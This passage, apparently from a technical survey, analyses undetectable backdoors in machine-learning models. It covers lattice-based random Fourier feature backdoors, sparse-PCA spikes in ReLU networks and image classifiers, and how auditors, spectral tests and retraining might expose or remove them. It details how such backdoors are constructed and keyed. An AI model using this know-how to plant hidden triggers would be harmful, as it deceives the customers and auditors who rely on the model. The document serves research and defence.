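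Detectors that look for unusual internal activity may work better on compiled circuits than on ordinary backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, which their developers deliberately trained with harmless triggers. It warns that backdoors learned in pre-training may work through a model's normal mechanisms and leave little for such detectors to find. A compiled circuit adds a new mechanism, which has to process every prompt to check for the trigger. Domunco and colleagues describe the 2024 backdoors as undetectable by efficient methods that examine activations. That description seems too strong if it means that nobody could notice the circuit, because a secure hash function keeps the trigger secret but doesn't conceal the computation.

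Disabling the hidden behaviour is easier than decrypting it. If damage to the circuit changes even one bit of the hash, the trigger no longer matches and the hidden behaviour stays locked. As with a signature verifier, pruning inactive units could cause such damage, while ordinary fine-tuning or slight noise in the weights might leave the circuit working.

Draguns and colleagues report that their backdoors withstood the mitigation methods they tested. This evidence covers only those methods. The claim that nobody can find the trigger depends instead on the hash function being hard to invert and the trigger being impossible to guess.

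## Random Fourier feature networks backdoored through their random numbers

The backdoors described so far add a signature checker, an obfuscated program or a hash function to the model, but Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for random Fourier feature networks adds no component. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the client's data and changes only how it draws the random numbers in the first layer. If certain lattice problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to a tester who also has the training data.

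### A frozen layer of random cosines

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by measuring its similarity to the training examples. The network has one hidden layer of m units. For an input x with d coordinates, unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws each coordinate of gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and the phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training keeps these values fixed and finds only the output weights wᵢ. The network returns the sign of the sum of all the wᵢφᵢ(x).

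Random cosines are useful because together they measure the distance between inputs. For two inputs x and y, twice the product of a unit's values, averaged over many units, is close to exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and about 0.007 for inputs a distance of 0.5 apart. With enough units, a linear classifier on these features performs almost as well as one that compares inputs directly.

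### Half a turn in every unit

The backdoor key is a vector v for which gᵢ·v is close to a whole number plus one half in every unit. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds v to the input, which shifts each unit's phase by gᵢ·v turns. Whole turns leave a cosine unchanged, so the remaining half turn roughly negates each unit's output.

Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.10 for some unit, so its value is cos(2π × 0.10) = 0.81. If gᵢ·v = 3.51, adding v to x changes the phase to 3.61, which is equivalent to 0.61 because the three full turns have no effect. The unit's new value is cos(2π × 0.61) = −0.77, compared with −0.81 for a shift of exactly one half.

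Since every unit approximately changes sign, so does the weighted sum, whatever the weights are. If each gᵢ·v is within τ of a half-integer, each unit's new output is within 2πτ of the negative of its old one. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the new sum is within 2πτ√m of the negative of the original, and the label flips if the original sum was further than that from zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps the sum at least 1/m^a away from zero on all valid inputs, for some constant a, and choose τ small enough to keep the error below that margin. They add that ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples could handle inputs closer to the boundary.

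The argument also holds only if the output has no constant term. Many linear classifiers have a constant term, and the key does not reverse its sign, so an input keeps its label if the constant is larger in absolute value than the weighted sum of the features.

### Gaussian pancakes

For a key v to work, the trainer has to draw the gᵢ from an unusual distribution. If v has length γ, the components of the gᵢ along v must lie near ±1/(2γ), ±3/(2γ) and so on, at intervals of 1/γ. The gᵢ remain Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. The points therefore form thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes. For a key of length 6.3, the layers are 0.16 apart, so about a dozen lie within one standard deviation of the centre.

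Finding the hidden direction is a version of learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. In LWE, the solver must find a fixed secret vector s from many equations of the form a·s ≈ b modulo q, where each a is a random vector of whole numbers. Gaussian elimination would find s quickly if the equations were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method for noisy ones. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on LWE being hard.

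Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole-number vectors with Gaussian ones. In their problem, CLWE, the solver receives pairs (y, z) where y is a Gaussian vector and

z = γ(y·u) + e modulo 1.

Here u is a secret vector of length 1 and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the pairs with z near 0 gives pancakes centred close to the multiples of 1/γ. Goldwasser and colleagues instead keep the pairs with z near 1/2, and use v = γu as the key.

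The hardness proof of Bruna and colleagues requires γ to be at least twice the square root of the dimension, so the key is long. Goldwasser and colleagues shorten it by hiding the pancakes in k randomly chosen coordinates and filling the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers. With k = d^(1/c), the key changes k coordinates and has length 2√k. For example, if d = 10,000 and c = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. Raising c to 4 shortens the key to 6.3, but then the proof relies on a problem with only ten dimensions.

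### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The security proof relies on two problems about lattices in n dimensions, where α can be any fixed power of n:

- GapSVP asks whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector is shorter than a given length ℓ or at least αℓ long.
- SIVP asks for n independent lattice vectors, none more than α times as long as the best possible set requires.

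The assumption is that at least one of these has no efficient quantum algorithm. The proof shows how a backdoor detector would provide one:

1. **From networks to pancakes.** Someone with vectors of unknown origin can use them as the first layer, train the output weights honestly and give the network to the detector. The detector's answer shows whether the vectors were pancakes or ordinary Gaussians.
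2. **From pancakes to CLWE.** Filtering on z turns CLWE pairs into pancakes and random pairs into ordinary Gaussian vectors, so the detector also solves CLWE.
3. **From CLWE to nearby lattice points.** Every lattice L has a dual, made up of the vectors whose inner product with each vector in L is a whole number. Suppose t = p + r, where p is in the dual and r is a short unknown offset. For any y in L, y·p is a whole number, so y·t and y·r are equal modulo 1. With random y from L and a little added noise, the pairs (y, y·t modulo 1) are therefore CLWE pairs whose secret direction is that of r. A CLWE solver can be used to find r, and therefore p.
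4. **From nearby points to short vectors.** A quantum procedure of Regev's uses this ability to produce shorter random vectors in L. Repeating the last two steps eventually gives vectors short enough to solve GapSVP and SIVP.

Each round loses a factor of √n in length, so γ has to be at least 2√n to make up for it. Because the procedure works on every lattice, even a detector that succeeded only on randomly generated backdoors could be used to solve the hardest instances, which is much better evidence of security than the failure of particular attacks.

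Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, gave a more direct hardness proof for CLWE that needs no quantum step. They start with ordinary LWE equations and add Gaussian noise until both the errors and the vectors are continuous. They then convert the uniform vectors to Gaussian ones that are the same modulo 1, and rescale and rotate the secret. Hardness results for LWE therefore carry over to CLWE.

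Their reduction also allows a smaller γ and a secret with few non-zero coordinates, so the backdoor key can be shorter and change fewer coordinates. If we assume only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, γ can be as small as n^δ for any δ > 0. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, as many cryptographers believe, γ only has to be slightly larger than √(log n).

### Spectral tests and lattice reduction

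Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a model's data vary more than expected. Pancakes add almost no variance in any direction unless the key is short. With very thin layers and a key of length γ = 1/2, the variance of the gᵢ along the key is 1.14 instead of 1, which an auditor could notice given enough units. At length 1 it is 1.0000002, and detecting the difference would take tens of trillions of units. At length 6.3 the difference is below 10^−300. Bruna and colleagues show that the number of samples this test needs grows exponentially with γ². An auditor gets only m samples from a network.

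More elaborate averages do not help much either. A statistical-query algorithm can request the average of any function over the distribution, but it receives each answer only to limited precision. According to *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022), many proofs that such algorithms fail start from an earlier "parallel pancakes" construction. For their own pancakes, Bruna and colleagues prove without any unproven assumption that such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise, when γ is around √n and the noise is not too small.

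How long it takes to detect the backdoor depends largely on the length of the key. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) considers CLWE with noise of 0.001. Fitting polynomials of degree proportional to γ² solves it in time n^O(γ²), and if LWE is as hard as people believe, no method can be much faster. Making the change to the input less noticeable therefore makes the backdoor easier to find.

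Lattice reduction is outside the statistical-query bound because it works with individual vectors instead of averages. It solves noiseless CLWE in polynomial time. From n + 1 pairs, the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, finds integers cᵢ that make the sum of the cᵢyᵢ much shorter than 1/γ. Then γ times that sum's projection on u is less than 1/2 in absolute value, so the "modulo 1" has no effect. The matching sum of the cᵢzᵢ therefore gives an exact linear equation for u, and n such equations determine it.

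The cᵢ can be enormous, and they magnify any noise in the zᵢ. Bruna and colleagues note that the attack still works if the noise is exponentially small in n, but noise that shrinks only as a fixed inverse power of n stops it when n is large. The attacker therefore cannot make the flips arbitrarily precise.

None of this protects a small key, because with few dimensions and many units, a solver can find short combinations with small cᵢ, which magnify the noise much less. Lattice-based encryption typically uses many hundreds of dimensions for this reason. A ten-dimensional secret like the one in the example above would be easy to find for anyone who knew which coordinates to examine.

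### Retraining, rounding and leaked keys

Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept because people normally train every layer of a network. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further gradient descent.

Whether retraining removes the backdoor depends on which layer the customer retrains. New output weights do not remove it, because the key still flips the sign of every unit's output and therefore of any weighted sum of them. Training the first layer could remove it. With a key of length 6.3, a change of 0.04 in gᵢ along the key's direction moves the phase by a quarter turn, enough to spoil the flip in that unit. Ordinary training does not specifically push the weights in that direction, so how much retraining this would take is an empirical question.

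The key also works only if the model accepts precise real numbers as inputs. If the key changes ten coordinates and the model accepts only whole numbers, rounding adds an error of length about 0.9, which moves the phases almost at random. A model that takes loan applications with a handful of whole-number fields would be hard to backdoor this way.

A single before-and-after pair reveals the key, which also gives the customer nearly conclusive evidence of tampering. In an honest network, if a vector v is chosen without looking at the weights, gᵢ·v is within 0.001 of a half-integer for about one unit in 500. If this happens for all 1,200 units, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even before a leak, a customer who keeps logs might notice the same offset between many pairs of otherwise unrelated inputs.

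### A working version in Python

In September 2026, researchers at Old Dominion University and the NSA's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research built the whole backdoor with two standard numerical libraries, numpy and scipy. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes two ways to sample the pancake vectors. The rejection sampler draws ordinary Gaussian vectors and keeps those that fall close enough to a layer. The exact sampler picks a layer at random and places a vector in it. When τ is small, the exact sampler is much faster, because the rejection sampler can take tens of millions of draws to fill one network.

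The main test used 1,200 units, 6,000 training examples and inputs with 64 coordinates, ten of which the key changed. The backdoored network was right 68.8% of the time and one without the backdoor 68.4%. Neither was a good classifier, but the backdoor did not reduce accuracy.

| Tolerance τ | Sampler | Labels flipped by the key | Labels flipped by a random fake key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rejection | 82.8% | 49.0% |
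| 0.001 | Rejection | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | Exact | 99.9% | 50.0% |

In another run at the loosest setting, the key worked 86.9% of the time. Under the theorem it should always work, and it fell short because of the choice of τ. The researchers' program picked the largest value that met its other conditions, which made √m·τ 3.46, far too large to guarantee a flip. With τ = 0.001, √m·τ is 0.035. The original proof is little help in choosing τ because the right value depends on how close the trained network's sums come to zero, which the attacker cannot know in advance. The researchers also found that the proof does not carefully justify its choice of τ, although any sufficiently small value works.

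They then ran six statistical tests. Three examined the first-layer weights, for example by comparing them with a Gaussian distribution or checking for outlying eigenvalues, and three compared the outputs of honest and backdoored networks. They found no significant difference in any of the six. Tests on ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 input coordinates and keys that changed up to 40 of them, gave the same result.

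This is very weak evidence of undetectability. At these key lengths, the weights' variance along the key differs from that of honest weights by an amount far too small for any computer to measure, so the backdoored networks would have passed the weight tests even if the hidden direction were easy to find by other means. The researchers also ran their tests on pairs of honest networks to check the tests' sensitivity, and again found no differences, but this only shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms. To show that the tests can detect tampering, the researchers would have had to run them on a backdoor with a known flaw.

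They also expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates. The security proof suggests it becomes harder, because the hidden lattice problem has as many dimensions as the key has non-zero coordinates. They did not try lattice reduction, and they acknowledge that nothing shows the sizes they used are cryptographically meaningful. They also did not test persistence or let a tester adapt its queries to earlier answers.

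The implementation shows that planting this backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills. It is still unknown whether the backdoor would stay hidden from a capable auditor at a practical size.

### Stronger adversarial examples without the key

The most serious objection is that the backdoor key may not be useful, because people without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than its holder can. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, and put the construction's backdoor strength at less than one.

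A short calculation shows that an outsider with a copy of the network can flip the label by adding random vectors of length 1 to the input until one works, which takes about two attempts. Each vector changes every gᵢ·x by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 1, or a whole turn, so the new phases are almost unrelated to the old ones. The sign of the sum is then close to a coin toss, unless the altered input lands near other training examples, which is unlikely in many dimensions. The key is at least twice as long as these vectors, and 6.3 times as long in the main test above. The outsider can also flip the label by changing a single coordinate by about 1, whereas the key changes many coordinates.

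The fake keys in the Python implementation support the same conclusion. Their flip rate is about 49%, so someone who can try several random vectors on the same input will probably succeed within a few attempts. The researchers, however, treat that rate as proof that only the real key works.

Goldwasser and colleagues claim that their backdoor needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do (about d^ε against √d), but √d is an upper limit for all non-trivial classifiers, and particular kinds of network can have much closer adversarial examples. Random Fourier feature networks do, because the outputs of their units change completely when the input moves a distance of about 0.5. Rescaling the inputs would not help the key holder, because it scales the key and the outsider's vector by the same factor.

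The key still has some advantages over a random change. It works on nearly every input at the first attempt, without access to the model, so its holder could sell it as a fixed recipe. It also flips the sign of the weighted sum while leaving its size almost unchanged, so the wrong answer has as much confidence as the right one would have had. A random change usually leaves a sum near zero, which a cautious customer could treat as "don't know".

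The objection does not affect the proof that the backdoor is white-box undetectable, but it weakens the argument that undetectable backdoors prevent anyone from certifying robustness, at least for these networks. That argument holds only if honest models have no adversarial examples within the backdoor's reach, and honest random Fourier feature networks have many. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the output weights can come from a training method with certified robustness. But such a certificate covers only small changes to the values of the hidden units, and a modest change to the input can alter all of those values completely. A reliable test of robustness to input changes would therefore reject both honest and backdoored networks.

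## Sparse hidden directions: from random ReLU networks to trained image classifiers

In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box undetectable backdoor, for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs instead of cosines. (A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) As with random Fourier features, the dishonest trainer changes only the random first-layer weights, here by making them vary a little too much in one secret direction. In May 2026, two groups tried to extend the idea to the kind of image classifiers people train in practice.

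### Too much variance in a few coordinates

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. Sparse PCA is the same task when the direction involves only a few of the coordinates. In the detection version, a tester receives t vectors with d random coordinates each, and must decide between two possibilities:

- All the coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the variance is 1 in every direction.
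- The variance is 1 + θ along a secret direction v, and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The vector v has length 1 and only k non-zero coordinates.

In symbols, the vectors come either from N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The number θ is the strength of the "spike". How large it must be before a tester notices depends on the method:

- Ordinary PCA works once θ is larger than about √(d/t).
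- Measuring the variance of each coordinate separately works once θ is larger than about k√(log d/t). An evenly spread spike raises the variance of each of its k coordinates by only θ/k.
- Searching every set of k coordinates for a direction with too much variance works from about √(k log d/t).

Suppose d and t are both a million and k is 100. Ignoring constant factors, ordinary PCA needs θ to be about 1, the coordinate-by-coordinate test needs 0.4, and the exhaustive search needs 0.04. But the exhaustive search has to check about 10^442 sets of 100 coordinates. A spike with θ = 0.1 is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it.

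The main evidence that this gap is real comes from a problem about graphs called planted clique. Among n people, a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. With a million people, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. Someone then picks k people at random and introduces them all to one another. A tester who could check every group would notice a planted group of 100, but the known efficient methods work only when k is at least around √n, or 1,000 in this case. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet connected the two problems in 2013, and Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler strengthened the connection in 2019. An efficient test for much weaker spikes would also detect planted groups that no known efficient method can detect.

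This is a weaker foundation than the worst-case lattice problems behind the random Fourier feature backdoor. A detector for sparse spikes would only solve planted clique on random graphs, and nobody has shown that these instances are as hard as the worst cases of a standard problem. The evidence that planted clique is hard comes from decades of failed attempts to solve it efficiently and from proofs that certain broad families of algorithms cannot. A tester can also solve it in about n^(log n) steps by trying small groups of vertices, which is slow but much faster than the exponential time cryptographers usually want an attack to take.

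The guarantee is also weaker, because a tester can gain a small advantage by adding up the squares of all the numbers. The spike raises the expected total by θt, and the total has a standard deviation of about √(2td), so the shift is θ√(t/2d) standard deviations. With θ = 0.1 and t = d, the shift is 0.07 standard deviations, which is almost no evidence about a single model. But an auditor who combined the totals from 1,800 models by the same provider would see a shift of three standard deviations. Choudhary and colleagues accept that no backdoor based on sparse PCA can make the tester's advantage negligible.

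### The random ReLU network

The honest algorithm in the appendix draws m weight vectors gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and computes ReLU(gᵢ·x) for each. It answers +1 if their average exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise. Training sets only the threshold. The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from the spiked distribution instead and keeps v as the key. Each weight vector is one sample, so a tester who could recognise the backdoored network could also solve sparse PCA with t = m.

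To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λv to the input, which changes k coordinates. For an ordinary input of length 1, each gᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian and the average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. Adding λv raises the variance of gᵢ·x to about 1 + λ²(1 + θ), and the average output grows with the square root of the variance. With λ = 2.5 and θ = 0.5, the average rises to 1.29, far above any sensible threshold. The backdoor can only change a classification from −1 to +1.

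As with random Fourier features, outsiders can do at least as well without the key, because a longer input raises the average whatever its direction. Multiplying the input by 3.22 also gives an average of 1.29 and moves the input by 2.22, less than using the key does. Adding 3.06 to a single coordinate also works. Using the key changes the input less only when λ is above 2/θ (4 in this example), and a customer who checked the length of each input would notice a change that large.

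The spike also has to be weaker than the lemma in the appendix suggests. The lemma allows any constant θ when m is proportional to d, but with θ = 0.5 and m = d, the sum of squares gives a tester an advantage of about 0.14 regardless of the network's size. If k is far below √d, the coordinate-by-coordinate test does even better. For the advantage to tend to zero, θ has to shrink as the network grows, which also shrinks any benefit the key gives.

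Goldwasser and colleagues write that they made no effort to optimise this construction. It is meant to show that a white-box undetectable backdoor need not be based on lattices. The network is close to useless as a classifier because the average output is nearly the same for every input of length 1. With 10,000 units, it typically varies by about 0.006. The activation argument also assumes that all the output weights are non-negative. In an ordinary network their signs are mixed, so larger hidden outputs would partly cancel.

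### Noise as a reference for trained weights

A pre-trained classifier has no random first layer to tamper with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore leave its encoder alone, the part that turns an image into a list of features, and change only the fully connected layers that turn features into class scores. In such a layer, the weights leading into one unit form a column w of a matrix. The attacker replaces some of these columns with

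w + η + ξs,

where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, s is a secret sparse direction that the altered columns share, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each column.

The proof requires the noise because an honest column would otherwise be exactly w, and anyone who had w could see the change. Adding noise makes the changes to the columns samples from a Gaussian distribution with a spike of strength θ = σ²/τ², as in the sparse PCA problem.

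The backdoor key is a faint pattern that can be added to any image to shift the encoder's features along the first secret direction. The altered units respond to that shift and pass it to the next layer along a new sparse direction. The last layer turns it into a high score for the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary images have only a small component along the secret directions, so in theory their labels hardly change.

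The theorem compares the backdoored network with one that has the noise but not the spike. Someone with sparse PCA samples could multiply them by τ, add them to the original columns, and give the resulting network to a backdoor detector. That network would be backdoored if the samples had a spike, and clean but noisy if they didn't. A detector that could tell the two apart would therefore solve sparse PCA. The proof treats the original weights as public, so it also covers an auditor who has them. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d/t), where t is now the number of altered columns and d is the number of features entering the layer.

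Two steps of the proof are less well supported than the rest. First, in a network with several layers, the secret direction in one layer depends on the random numbers used in the previous layer. The paper argues that nobody can recover the earlier direction, but this is weaker than showing that a detector cannot exploit the dependence. Second, in the last layer, the attacker assigns the largest value of ξ to the target class. The reduction, which builds a network from sparse PCA samples, cannot do this because ξ is not visible in the samples. The paper argues that the order of the columns does not help someone who does not know s, which is plausible but not part of the reduction.

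The noisy network also has to be clean, which depends on how confidently the original network classifies inputs. The paper's lemma that the noise preserves labels covers only inputs on which the top class leads by a sufficient margin. The paper assumes that nearly all inputs meet this condition, though it sometimes says that the noise changes no labels. In its experiments, the noisy and original networks gave the same label to between 97.2% and 99.97% of test images.

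### Results on nine image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The last column below gives the backdoor's success rate after a defender trained the fully connected layers for 20 more passes over a few hundred clean images. All figures are averages over ten runs.

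| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Backdoor success | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
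| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

On the unaltered networks, the same patterns moved only 0.3% to 28.6% of images into the target class, so the planted weights clearly matter. But the pattern may change each colour value by up to 24 steps out of 255, three times the limit commonly used in robustness tests. An outsider with the weights can usually fool an undefended classifier within the smaller limit by computing a separate change for each image. The key holder's advantage is that one pattern works on most images. This reuse also means that a single before-and-after pair reveals the pattern, as with the random Fourier feature key.

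Further training worked well against the backdoors in some networks but had little effect on those in others. Even where the backdoor survived, one pass over the data restored much of the lost accuracy, so a customer could easily conclude the model was now safe.

The researchers also ran three detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from its effect on the pixels (Neural Cleanse), the internal features (FeatureRE) or both (UNICORN). They ran each on 90 backdoored networks and 90 noisy clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored networks and 31 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, so neither distinguished the two groups. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored networks and 15 clean ones, which suggests a weak but real signal.

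### A spike far above the proven limit

These experiments do not test the theorem, because the spikes were much too strong for it to apply. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and ten altered columns, the theorem's limit of k√(log d/t) is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues used spike strengths θ between about 9,200 and 25,600. They argue that the ratio of θ to k does not increase with the width of the layer, which is compatible with the theorem as the width tends to infinity. But with ten altered columns, even at the smallest ratio they used, the limit would not reach θ until the number of inputs to the layer had more than 700,000 digits.

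An auditor with the original weights could find such a spike easily. Ordinary PCA needs a strength of only about √(512/10), or 7. Even the sum of squares is enough, since the weakest of these spikes adds about 18 times as much to it as the noise does. The altered columns would all differ from the originals along nearly the same line. The three detectors had no originals to compare with and were not designed to find this.

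Accuracy alone reveals many of the backdoors. The noisy clean ResNet-18 networks scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 (standard deviation 0.6 points), and the backdoored ones scored 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 85% would reject more than 90% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the clean ones. A customer who downloads an unfamiliar model may not know what score to expect, but the theorem allows the tester to know it. Only the Vision Transformers kept nearly all their accuracy.

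A much weaker spike might not work. The paper's bound on how well a hidden layer passes on the signal is positive only if σ is larger than τ/c, where c is the fraction of ordinary images on which an altered unit is active. With c = 1/2, θ must be above 4, but PCA starts to work at 7 in a layer of this size, so the usable range is narrow. The bound is conservative and wider layers leave more room, so a hidden and effective version may exist, but the experiments do not demonstrate one.

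The paper also uses a variant whose secret direction is sparse only after a rotation that the attacker derives from the encoder's response to the pattern. The published proof for this variant starts from a spike along a fixed, known coordinate, which anyone could detect by measuring the variance along it. The paper says, without proof, that outsiders cannot predict the direction because the search for a pattern can end in many different places.

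### Directions the network has already learned

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* hides a backdoor in the features a network has learned, rather than in added noise. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have a direction in its internal features along which a deer becomes more like a horse. Researchers can find such a direction, known as a concept activation vector, by fitting a linear classifier to the features of the two classes. The paper calls these directions backdoor channels. One of its authors is Kristian Gjøsteen, who reported the bias in Dual EC to NIST in 2006.

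The attacker makes the direction sparse by keeping only its largest coordinates, then strengthens the weights of one late layer along it. The attacker then merges that layer into the output layer, so the architecture is still the one the customer ordered. Adding a pattern to an image pushes the image's features along the strengthened direction and into the target class. Unlike the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, this one works for only a single pair of classes.

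The researchers tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets: BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and PathMNIST (tissue samples). They tried two pairs of classes for each combination of model and dataset, and the table shows one pair for each.

| Model | Dataset | Change of class | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model | Accuracy, clean and backdoored |
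|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BloodMNIST | basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 98%, 98% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94%, 91% |
| ResNet-18 | DermaMNIST | melanoma to dermatofibroma | 57% | 98% | 77%, 73% |
| ResNet-18 | PathMNIST | background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93%, 84% |
| ViT | BloodMNIST | basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99%, 99% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95%, 94% |
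| ViT | DermaMNIST | melanoma to dermatofibroma | 52% | 97% | 75%, 76% |
| ViT | PathMNIST | fat to background | 96% | 100% | 94%, 94% |

In some rows of the table, the planted weights add very little. For example, one pattern makes even a clean model classify 91% of cars as trucks. The table probably also overstates the backdoor's benefit in other rows, because the researchers designed each pattern for the backdoored model and then tested it on the clean one. A pattern designed for the clean model would be a fairer comparison. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is true for the Vision Transformer but not for a ResNet-18 that lost nine points on tissue samples.

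The defences included pruning, further training, limits on the size of the weights, random noise in the weights, and two methods that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. The paper concludes that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable, but its figures include partial exceptions. For one pair of tissue classes on ResNet-18, limiting the size of the weights reduced the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35% and lowered accuracy by three points. The same pattern had worked 27% of the time on the clean model, so this simple defence removed most of what the backdoor had added. For one pair of blood cell classes, it reduced the success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% on the clean model, and lowered accuracy by one point.

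### The conjectured test

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* conjectures that its backdoor is undetectable but does not prove it. Suppose honest training produces weights from an unknown distribution with covariance S, while the backdoored weights have covariance S′ + θvvᵀ, where S′ is close to S. An auditor receives one set of weights and must decide which distribution it came from. The researchers conjecture that, for some choices of layer size and θ, no practical test can do this with useful reliability, even if the auditor knows θ and v.

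The sparse PCA hardness assumption gives no support here, because the sparse PCA problem is hard only when v is unknown. If the weights were Gaussian, an auditor who knew v could measure the variance along it and compare it with 1. In this backdoor, v is not random, and an auditor can estimate it by fitting the same kind of linear classifier. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing how much variance an honest network would have along v. Training also creates strong directions, so a large variance along v could just as well have been learned in training.

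The auditor therefore lacks information rather than computing power. Training several honest networks would show how much variance they usually have along the direction that separates two classes, and that could be enough to determine whether a network has a backdoor. The paper rules this out by assuming that the customer cannot train clean models. This is reasonable for a customer who outsourced training for lack of data or computers, but less so for a professional auditor. In the paper's experiments, training an honest network took only five passes over the data, starting from public weights.

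The strength of the spike also matters. The researchers used θ = 0.1 throughout and say they have no well-defined range for choosing it. The weights of a newly added layer with 512 or more units usually have a variance well below 0.01, so the spike was probably large compared with the rest of the layer. Merging the layer into the output layer makes the spike harder to see, but the conjecture concerns the layer before it is merged.

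### What each stand-in costs

The distribution of trained weights is unknown, so proving undetectability requires a substitute for it. Random ReLU networks avoid this problem because their honest weights are Gaussian by definition, but these networks have no practical use.

The noisy reference used by Choudhary and colleagues allows useful networks, but it weakens the theorem's implications for a real audit. Suppose someone uploads a copy of a well-known model, and an auditor has the original. Subtracting one from the other reveals extra noise in certain columns. If the spike is weak enough for the theorem to apply, the auditor cannot tell whether the noise hides a backdoor. But a faithful copy should contain no such noise, so the auditor can reject the model anyway.

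The theorem matters more when the attacker trained the original model and never released it, because the auditor then has to recognise the noise without a clean copy. In a hidden layer, the auditor can at least use the unaltered columns for comparison. In the ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer experiments, the attacker altered every column of the final layer, so the auditor has no unaltered columns to use.

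*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* criticises the noisy reference because it is not a distribution that occurs naturally. It also objects that the proof assumes ReLU units, but this matters less because the assumption is used to show that the signal reaches the output, not to prove undetectability. The Norwegian researchers use the natural distribution as their reference, so they have no theorem. They acknowledge that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not yet exist. Their backdoor is also easier to expose by comparing it with a clean copy, because the two networks would differ only in the output layer.

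Customers and trainers could also agree to make the noise part of honest training. The noisy networks would then be the real reference distribution, and a sufficiently weak spike would nearly meet the 2022 definition of white-box undetectability, with a distinguishing advantage that tends to zero but is not negligible. This resembles the assumption of Kalavasis and colleagues that honest suppliers obfuscate their models, but adding noise is much less demanding than obfuscation. The noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points in the experiments, though customers would still need a reason to want it. Leaving one layer at its random starting values avoids the need for noise, because that layer's honest distribution is already known.

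## Deep networks with a frozen random first layer

In "Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks", posted in July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues study networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values while training adjusts all the later ones. A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in the random layer so well that even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether it is there. The backdoor lets the key holder create invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a large amount that hardly changes the output.

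### Three constraints on the network

The network computes F(x) = g(Ax). The input x is a list of n numbers, the matrix A compresses it to m numbers, and g stands for all the later layers.

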